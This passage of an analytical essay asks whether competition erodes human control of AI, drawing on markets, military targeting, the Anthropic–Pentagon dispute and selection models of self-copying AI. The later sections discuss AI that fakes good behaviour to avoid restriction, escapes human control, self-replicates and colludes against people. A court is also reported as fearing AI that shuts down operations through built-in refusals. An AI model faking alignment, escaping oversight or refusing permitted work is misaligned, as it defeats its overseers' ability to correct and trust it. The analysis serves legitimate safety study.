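The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 is the best evidence that a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading after an extreme price movement, can work. Regulators concluded that the pause gave traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset, according to the summary in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). The SEC and the exchanges soon introduced circuit breakers for individual shares across all US markets, and from 2013 a new system also blocked trades outside a moving price range. A pause stops a fall from feeding on itself but doesn't supply buyers. On 24 August 2015, the new system paused trading nearly 1,300 times, yet some funds still traded far below the value of the shares they held.

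Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the exchange. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access and requires their chief executives to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight was already subject to this rule when it lost $460 million. It did not adequately check the orders leaving its system against those coming in, and its limits on total financial exposure were not connected to the account that received the trades. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. European Union law has gone further since 2018, and firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

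Under these measures, people set the limits in advance and decide what to do after a halt, and software enforces the limits at the speed of trading. This preserves human control as long as the limits work, but none of the measures restored human approval of individual orders.

Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits do not remove the reward for speed. Budish and colleagues proposed to remove it with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. A firm with a lead of 10 microseconds would gain from it only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, or one time in 10,000. If the news came earlier, a firm whose offer it had made out of date would have time to cancel, and if the firm did not, buyers would have to outbid one another. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that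 ending the races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17 per cent. In their letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues said that batching should also make small flash crashes less likely.

Exchanges have made little use of batch auctions. Cboe runs periodic auctions for European shares, but only alongside continuous trading, and Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch matching to continuous trading in 2020. A few exchanges have instead adopted speed bumps, short delays that reduce the value of being first. Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms that profit from races to trade first have a strong incentive to keep the current rules. A workable remedy can therefore go unused for years, which gives some support to the fifth premise, that nothing stops the process in time.

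Retail pricing has had fewer restraints. Clark and Ershov explain that in most jurisdictions a firm can decide on its own to use pricing software without breaking competition law, even if prices then rise. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue that regulators need to address this harm even when firms do not collude.

Since April 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon. Tageblatt's *Hunderte Tankstellen wegen Preisverstößen bestraft* (2026) reports that the authorities had penalised hundreds of stations for violations by July. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first review found that stations had cut their price changes to six or seven a day and that prices were steadier but probably no lower. About two-thirds of the independent stations in an industry survey wanted to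 abolish the rule, and Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* reports their complaint that it pushes prices up. A government can evidently slow automated pricing across a whole country, but that does not guarantee lower prices.

### Where the comparison is weak

The software in these studies does one job. A pricing program cannot hire staff or sign a lease, and its owner can describe in advance most of what it might do wrong. General-purpose AI agents are harder to limit in this way, and brokers have started to let them trade. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of such trading in July 2026, after the broker Robinhood released new AI tools. In *AI's Next Flash Crash?* (2026), Dempster, a senior director at the broker TradeStation, urges brokers to change their controls before a crash forces them to.

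There is little evidence that these agents make money. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on their own. After about two weeks, four had lost more than a quarter of their money and two had made a profit. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, and models have improved greatly since. They are still far too slow to compete for trades decided in microseconds, so any advantage would have to come from judgement or from how much information they can read. If thousands of investors relied on the same few models, their agents might sell at the same moment, and limits on individual accounts would not prevent that.

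Trading also has central points of control that most of the economy lacks. The futures contract at the centre of the 2010 crash trades on only one exchange, which can halt all trading in it immediately. American shares trade on many exchanges and other venues, but a single regulator can impose the same rules on every stockbroker. Freight firms that negotiate by email, by contrast, do not go through an exchange that could halt all their negotiations.

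The owners of trading firms and petrol stations kept control of their businesses after automating them. They kept the profits, chose how much money to risk and could switch their systems off. Knight's faulty system ran for 45 minutes because staff did not find and stop the fault sooner, not because the software resisted them. These markets provide good evidence that competition can remove people from individual decisions, but almost none that people then lose control of the firms.

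## Military competition and the cost of refusing

People often think the argument that a minority could cause everyone to lose control of AI is strongest in war. A trading firm loses a few pounds when a faster rival trades first and can still make a living, but an army that reacts too slowly may lose a ship or a war and get no chance to learn from the mistake. Governments can also force all firms to keep human approval, while no higher authority can do the same to states. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states therefore build up their own strength even if they have no wish to dominate anyone, and that AI-enabled weapons are increasingly essential to that strength. Secrecy adds to the problem because a state cannot easily learn whether people approve what a rival's weapons do, whereas a freight firm can find out how fast a rival quotes by asking for a quote.

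Two states that both prefer restraint may still abandon it when the stakes are high and each keeps its choices secret. Suppose they lose nothing if both require human approval of every strike, and each loses 30 if both drop the requirement. If only one drops it, that state loses 10 through accidents and the other loses 100 through defeat. This is a stag hunt, and each state will keep the requirement only if it is at least 87.5 per cent sure that the other will. If the loss from defeat is 1,000 instead of 100, it must be 99 per cent sure.

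The example assumes that requiring human approval leads to defeat, which is true of only some military decisions. If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, and the missile travels at one kilometre per second, the crew has 25 seconds before it arrives. Since about 1980, the US Navy has therefore had guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, though the crew decides when to switch them on. A bomber attacking a building rarely faces such a short deadline, but a large number of targets can make it hard to have a person approve each one.

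### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose 20 officers each spend ten hours a day checking proposed targets. If intelligence staff find 50 targets a day by hand, the officers have four hours for each. They can look for recent images, find out who uses the building and consult a lawyer. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have 12 minutes for each, and if it proposes 10,000, they have 72 seconds.

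The AI can become unsupervised in practice even while officers still sign every order. As the commander gets more targets and plans more strikes, the officers drop the slowest checks first and then rely on the software's own summary, which leaves them with no independent information that could contradict it. Officers have to justify the delay only when they reject a target. After hundreds of proposals that seem correct, they may also stop expecting errors, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do late in their coding sessions.

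Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024) describes something close to this in the war in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, up to 3,700 people on the list would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. The account rests on anonymous sources, but several of them described the same routine.

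The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved AI on a larger scale. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on each, because armies usually prepare many of their first targets before a war and a large staff can check many at once.

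One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

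Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly mistakes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed old maps. So the Minab strike does not prove that AI chose the school or that a slower process would have spared it. But if the press reports are right, a reviewer with time to look at recent images might have caught the error.

### Drones that outlast their radio link

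The advantage of removing the operator is easier to measure in Ukraine. Small attack drones usually send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Jamming breaks the link, often just before the drone reaches its target. Both armies have therefore developed drones that can finish an attack alone. In the most common arrangement, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch.

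Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army would then need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten, an advantage few businesses could ignore.

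A person still chooses what most of these drones attack, and only the flying is autonomous. The next step is a drone that searches an area and picks its own target, which helps most where jamming completely blocks the pilot's view. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could already do this. This is Ukraine's description of its enemy's weapon, but it illustrates how such a capability could put pressure on the other side.

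Both armies also get around jamming without giving up the pilot, by flying drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio, though it adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. These drones show that jamming gives armies a reason to adopt any control link that survives it, and that people can sometimes match the performance of an autonomous weapon by improving the link.

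### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the best-documented case of an actor suffering for insisting on limits, the actor was a supplier, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies began using its AI model, Claude, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

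In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Limiting Claude to lawful uses would not have settled the concern about autonomous warfare, because a 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not a person's approval of each strike.

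In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the company's restrictions.

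Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The war on Iran began on 28 February. Although the Pentagon had just called Claude a danger to national security, the orders gave it up to six months to replace Claude, so it could still use it in the war.

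Hegseth formalized the designation in early March under two laws. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic filed two lawsuits because challenges under each law go to a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the Pentagon had not behaved as if it really feared sabotage, since one of its senior officials wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

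On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation by two votes to one. The case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned a 2018 supply-chain law. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters,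 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, had argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil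 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, which told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The penalty could also reach further than the law required. More than 100 business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means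 For Gov't Contractors*.

The case shows how little one supplier's refusal restrains a buyer that has alternatives. The Pentagon had a new deal within hours. Other suppliers learned that they could lose far more than one contract by refusing. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity, so their support did not commit their employers to refuse anything.

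The dispute is much weaker evidence that competition puts those who keep humans in control at a disadvantage. A powerful customer imposed the penalty, and no rival had outperformed Anthropic by removing people from decisions. Lin attributed the measures to a wish to make a public example of the company, which is a political motive. Neither court found that the Pentagon had used Claude to kill without human approval. Hegseth's stated objection was that a private company wanted "veto power" over military operations, so the two sides were also arguing about which people should be in control. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had still begun to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, by April, so a supplier with a good enough product may be able to refuse some demands and keep some of its customers.

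### Smaller wars and lower standards

A weaker army in a long war may have more reason than a great power to accept unreliable AI, though most writing about AI and war concerns the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. It reports 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in a dataset that starts in 1946.

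Kempkey and colleagues propose that such wars lower standards for using AI in two ways. An army short of time and money may deploy a system before testing it properly, because delay means more deaths now, while a failure of control is only a possibility. It may also give the system wider permissions. A government that has lost officials and officers to years of fighting could use AI to fill their posts in intelligence, logistics or command, replacing the people who would have supervised it. The researchers consider this most plausible in fragile states.

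Failures are also harder to correct in a war zone. Outsiders may not see that an AI system has gone wrong, or may be unable to tell its actions from those of the people fighting. Even if they identify the failure, there may be no one with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down. Satellite images and AI-assisted monitoring could make some failures easier to see, but would not give anyone safe access to the system.

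Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not quantify it. The argument depends on smaller states and armed groups getting highly capable AI, and on safer systems being slower or less useful. They also point out that war may make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure in battle can be devastating.

### Why armies might keep people in charge

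Commanders who want to win need weapons they can control. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic, worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry is also a reason not to let an AI system choose its own targets.

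Armies have suffered losses from trusting automation too much. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the batteries had operated too automatically and recommended more operator involvement. Shooting down friendly aircraft makes an army more likely to lose, so here military self-interest favoured human control.

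Nuclear weapons are the area where governments have gone furthest to keep people in control. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control over nuclear decisions in 2022, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments that no inspector checks, but they suit the states that made them. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it does not have to decide within minutes and would gain little by dropping human approval. Dropping it would also raise the risk of an accidental launch, which could lead to the country's own destruction.

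The same reasoning gives much less protection against autonomous drones. If one cheap drone in a hundred attacks the wrong vehicle, the army that launched it loses a few hundred dollars, but civilians may die. Like the firm that bears only 30 per cent of its losses, an army that stops requiring human approval does not bear most of the harm from its errors. Self-interest therefore gives armies more reason to keep humans in control of rare, enormous decisions than of small ones repeated thousands of times.

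### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The group's last two sessions were scheduled for March and for late August to early September, before a conference in November to review the convention. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a result.

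Many states support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but some of those that matter most do not. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the opponents. In November 2025 the United States also voted against a further resolution in a committee of the Assembly. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. Even if governments agreed to open formal negotiations, they would still have to settle a text, ratify it and find a way to check compliance.

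A treaty based on the experts' draft would not require a person to approve every strike either. The draft would ban weapons that nobody can use in accordance with the laws of war, and would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. Commanders could meet this requirement by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act, then letting it choose its targets within those limits.

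## Independent AI systems as competitors in their own right

In the markets and wars described so far, unsupervised AI spreads because people decide to use it. But suppose the tenth freight firm's AI became an independent broker, kept its earnings, paid for its own computing and started a copy of itself whenever it could afford one. It would spread as long as it made money, even if no other firm wanted to imitate the tenth.

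The Conway Automaton was an attempt to build such a system, although nobody has shown that it covers its costs. Suppose a program did, earning $12 a day and spending $10 on computing. It saves the other $2 towards the $100 that a new copy costs, so the number of copies grows by about 2 per cent a day. A second version spends $1 of that $2 on checking that its work harms nobody, so it grows by 1 per cent a day. After a year, one copy of the first version has become nearly 1,400, and one copy of the second has become 38. In the replacement equation, the first version has a growth advantage of about 3.6 a year, so its share of all copies rises from 1 per cent to half in 15 months.

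Growth like this soon reaches a limit, because the copies compete for the same customers. If competition cuts each copy's income to $10.50 a day, the careless version still makes a daily profit of 50 cents, while the careful version loses 50 cents a day and eventually shuts down.

### Selection without a plan

Hendrycks makes this argument about AI in general. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for living things. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to products. Web browsers, for example, differ from one another, and developers build each version from the last. Many users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's current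 browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

AI agents easily meet the three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt them to different jobs, reuse old data and methods in new models, and copy whatever sells. Selection could also work much faster on AI than on animals, because its effects depend on the number of generations, and a new version of a program can follow the last one within minutes.

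Hendrycks's more controversial claim is that selection will favour AI that harms people. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also commit a profitable crime when nobody is looking. Similarly, if a business can easily switch off one AI system but depends on another for its daily work, the second will probably last longer. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because of their effect, whether or not the AI intends it. Even if some developers build considerate AI, other developers' less considerate AI may therefore outcompete it.

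An agent with more options can do at least as well as one with fewer, provided nobody else reacts to the options it has. But a customer who knows that an agent may cheat will pay it less or avoid it, and in the earlier delegation models a firm can gain by limiting its own options. Weak constraints are therefore most valuable to an agent when its victims can't tell it from a more constrained one until it is too late.

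The three conditions also show only that some selection will occur, not that it will be strong. Hendrycks points out that car designs and political parties meet them too, and these have not displaced humanity. AI could be different because it can act by itself and might eventually keep operating without people. The strength of selection depends on how many different agents there are, how quickly they change and how hard they compete. Hendrycks considers strong selection plausible but does not measure it.

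Nick Bostrom gave an earlier version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined digital minds, including simulated human brains, that could copy themselves whenever they could pay for the hardware. Some would spend part of their income on things people value, such as humour, art and friendship. Others would spend everything on work and copying, and these would gradually take over. In the extreme case, they would replace their own thinking with efficient modules that have no experiences, leaving an advanced civilisation with nobody in it whose welfare mattered.

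Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Such an authority could change which minds prosper. In the example of the two programs, a tax of more than $1 a day on every copy that skips the check would make the careful version grow faster. But the tax would have to apply everywhere a copy could run, so Bostrom thought separate governments might not manage it. An authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

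### When helping people pays

In these arguments, helping people only puts an AI at a disadvantage. Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* to find out when helping could be an advantage.

The model counts AI in "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same policy form a lineage, such as a family of models from one developer. In each cycle of training and deployment, an aligned instance spends a share c of its income on a service to people, while a self-directed instance spends everything on making more instances. "Aligned" describes only what an instance does, not any goals it may have. A lineage's policy is the share f of its instances that are aligned.

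In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m instances for the next cycle and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). But in a fraction p of cycles, something goes wrong for the whole lineage at once, because its instances share the same weights, data centres or power supply. People then decide which instances to restore. They restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. They make no mistakes at s = 1 and choose at random at s = 1/2. Each instance that people restore adds h_H instances to the next cycle. The lineage can also restore h_A per instance without human help.

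The lineage's average growth rate is then

p log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The term before the plus sign covers failures, and the term after it covers normal cycles. A larger aligned share makes failures less damaging but slows growth in normal cycles. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a single near-total loss can cancel the gains of many good cycles. If people judge perfectly and a lineage cannot restore itself, a wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure and then disappears. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run keeps some aligned instances as insurance, but usually not the maximum.

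The aligned share that natural selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is above 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts the help that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

In Lo and Zhao's example, a shared failure happens in one cycle out of 50 (p = 0.02), and helping people costs an instance a tenth of its income (c = 0.10). The table applies their formula to this case. Its columns compare the lineage's capacity to restore itself with people's capacity to restore it.

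| How accurately people direct help (s) | No self-restoration | One-tenth of human capacity | One-fifth of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% aligned | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

There are two thresholds. For a lineage that cannot restore itself at all, selection favours some alignment only if

s > [(1 − p)c + p]/[(1 − p)c + 2p]

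which is about 85.5 per cent here. And however accurately people judge, alignment disappears once

h_A/h_H ≥ p/[(1 − p)c]

which is about 0.20. In this example, AI that can do a fifth as much for itself as people can do for it gains nothing by helping them.

Being useful to people protects an AI lineage from its competitors only if people direct their help to the AI that benefited them. If aligned AI makes people richer and they then help all AI equally, the self-directed lineages get the same help without having to benefit people.

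Even where selection favours some alignment, the amount may be too small. If an aligned instance does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, people are worse off on balance unless at least half of all instances are aligned. The best case in the table reaches only 20 per cent. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, and the aligned share was high enough for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. This figure is not a forecast, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic.

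The outlook improves a lot if people also reward aligned AI in normal times. Let B be the reward as a share of an instance's ordinary income. Selection favours full alignment if (2s − 1)B ≥ c. With s at 95 per cent and c at 0.10, a reward of just over 11 per cent is enough. Customers who pay more for considerate AI would provide such a reward, and they seem a more dependable source of good behaviour than rescues after rare disasters. In the random combinations, a reward of 20 per cent raised the proportion with enough alignment from 2.4 to 36 per cent.

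These results come from a model, not from measurements of AI. Lo and Zhao stress that the frequency of shared failures, the accuracy of human help and the capacity for self-restoration are hard to estimate. Most of their results describe the eventual outcome of selection rather than its speed. In three simulated cases, the typical time to approach the favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations at 50 cycles per generation. The model also assumes that instances of a lineage act independently. If they all act together, the lineage cannot mix the two kinds of behaviour, and less self-restoration is enough to end alignment.

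### How people could lose that influence

The number of AI instances can grow faster than people's capacity to restore them. If people's total capacity is fixed, each additional instance leaves less help for the others, so h_A/h_H rises even if the AI gets no better at restoring itself. In the example above, if the ratio starts at 0.05 and people judge perfectly, selection favours an aligned share of 15 per cent. That share falls to 10 per cent when the number of instances doubles, and to 0.4 per cent when it doubles again.

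This loss of alignment becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help, which requires

p log h_A + (1 − p) log m > 0

For example, if the population grows by 5 per cent in each normal cycle and fails in one cycle out of 50, it can keep growing by restoring just over 9 per cent of itself after each failure. If it restores less, it cannot grow without limit. Failures shrink it again, which leaves more help for each instance, and alignment may return. In this model, AI that depends entirely on people for its recovery cannot drive them to extinction, because its own numbers would collapse as theirs fell.

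A lineage can also spend money on backups instead of on people. With help that is 95 per cent accurate, each 1 per cent of income spent on alignment buys about 9 per cent of the restoration that people can provide. If the same money buys more restoration through backups, selection favours dropping the service to people completely. The change is abrupt, so steady improvement in backup technology might have no visible effect for years and then end alignment.

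People may also stop choosing carefully which AI systems to help. Suppose 1,000 businesses each spend $100 a year finding out which AI systems behave well, and together they produce $500,000 in benefits that all of them share equally. A business that stops checking saves $100 and loses only 50 cents of its share, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Economists call such a shared benefit a public good. In the example with the 85.5 per cent threshold, if careful people never make mistakes and everybody else helps at random, about 71 per cent of people have to be careful before selection favours any alignment.

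Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two types who pass their behaviour on to their children. If all the benefit of being careful is shared, the careful type bears a burden the other type avoids, and eventually dies out. If careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, they can spread, but only if they start as a large enough share of the population. This part of the model is probably too pessimistic, since people can change their minds within a lifetime and can pay an inspector through taxes. But somebody still has to set up the inspectorate, and a business that expects others to pay for it has little reason to volunteer.

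### Breeding AI for obedience

People bred wolves into dogs, and they also choose which AI systems to train, buy and keep. If they consistently choose the useful and obedient ones, selection should produce AI that is more like a sheepdog than a wolf. Deliberate breeding can change behavior greatly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with farmed foxes, letting only the tamest breed. By the sixth generation, some whimpered for attention and licked the researchers' hands.

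Dogs also show that obedience can be a large advantage. The world now has hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, because people control most of the land and food. In the model's terms, people gave dogs a reward that far exceeded what they lost by obeying. But some dogs did live without people where they could. Australia's dingoes, for example, descend from dogs that people brought there thousands of years ago.

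Hendrycks replies that companies under competitive pressure select AIs for whatever keeps the company in business, rather than for obedience, so their choices have much the same effect as natural selection. This is too sweeping, because customers often want an AI that follows instructions, and a company can make money by selling one. His argument is more convincing where disobedience harms somebody other than the customer.

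Breeders also need to recognise the trait they want. Lo and Zhao consider people who restrict the copying of AI they judge to be self-directed. In their example, good behaviour reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Honest good behaviour wins only if the restriction reduces growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, AI that ignores people grows faster. Above it, faking does better, because a successful fake is never restricted, while well-behaved AI is sometimes restricted by mistake.

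Suppose most people keep selecting AI systems for obedience but a minority stops. The majority's systems stay obedient, but this does not slow the minority's AI if that AI can earn its own money and buy its own computing power. The comparison with dogs therefore works only if the majority controls so much of what AI needs that disobedient systems grow more slowly everywhere. Disobedient systems that no longer need the majority can quickly outgrow the obedient ones. In Lo and Zhao's model, with a 5 per cent penalty for helping, 50 cycles per human generation and no special help or reward for aligned AI, the number of fully aligned instances per self-directed one falls by about 92 per cent in one human generation.

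### Competition that rewards cooperation

Selection does not always favour the ruthless. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that human kindness evolved under severe competition, because groups that cooperated were stronger than individuals who fought each other. Competition need not eliminate variety either. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they have evolved into a huge number of forms. When one form becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success.

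In the example of the two programs, a modest boycott would remove the reward for carelessness. The careless version saves $1 a day by skipping the check. If customers who provide a tenth of its $12 income refused to deal with it, it would lose $1.20 a day and grow more slowly than the careful version. Those customers could be other AI systems, which might be better than people at sustaining a boycott because Millidge expects them to communicate faster, remember past behaviour for longer and perhaps read each other's internal states.

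Cooperation of this kind develops only when the participants have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, and can remember and punish cheating. Millidge acknowledges that AI might not meet these conditions. One system could become stronger than all the others combined, or AI could become so good at calculation that it cheats exactly when cheating benefits it. But an AI that is stronger than any single rival may still be weaker than all its rivals together. If a few people release dangerous AI into a world of mostly well-behaved systems, the majority has a strong reason to unite against it.

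This reply is plausible for how AI systems might treat each other, but much less so for how they would treat people. Hendrycks points out that exchanging help makes sense only while both sides have something to offer, and that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Highly capable AI systems might police cheating among themselves and still exclude people from their cooperation. Hendrycks nevertheless suggests helping AI systems form a coalition against selfish ones, but warns that its members could collude against people.

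A minority that stops selecting for obedience is therefore less dangerous if the other AI systems can recognise its AI, control enough trade or computing to hold it back, and care what happens to people. Competition might produce the ability to recognise cheats, but it gives AI systems no obvious reason to protect people who have nothing to trade. That reason would have to come from how people built most of the systems. Millidge also recommends making as many AI systems as possible well aligned, and hopes that direct links between brains and computers could keep people involved. But Millidge admits to having no good answers yet.

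### Exact copies

Software can copy itself exactly, whereas animals pass on their genes with mutations. If every AI system were an exact copy of one well-behaved original, there would be no variation for selection to act on. In the replacement equation, a variant with share x spreads at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), which is zero when x is zero.

AI systems differ from one another even when each is copied exactly. Several companies build AI, their customers adapt it, and two copies of the same model behave differently under different instructions. Accurate copying can even strengthen selection, because every copy of a successful careless program is as careless as the original. Identical copies also share weaknesses. Hendrycks argues that a successful agent might therefore vary its copies so that a rival could not defeat them all in the same way.

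Exact copying prevents selection only if nobody anywhere can alter a copy and let it spread. Once a minority does so, keeping the other copies identical only delays the result of selection. If a careless variant starts as one copy in a million and has the growth advantage of 3.6 a year from the example of the two programs, it makes up half of all copies in less than four years.

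## Whether widespread autonomy means lost control, and whether it can be reversed

The fourth premise is that people lose control of what they delegated and struggle to get it back. This is hardest to defend when every AI still acts for its owner. Even if all ten freight firms had stopped requiring human approval, their owners would keep the profits and could still switch the AI off.

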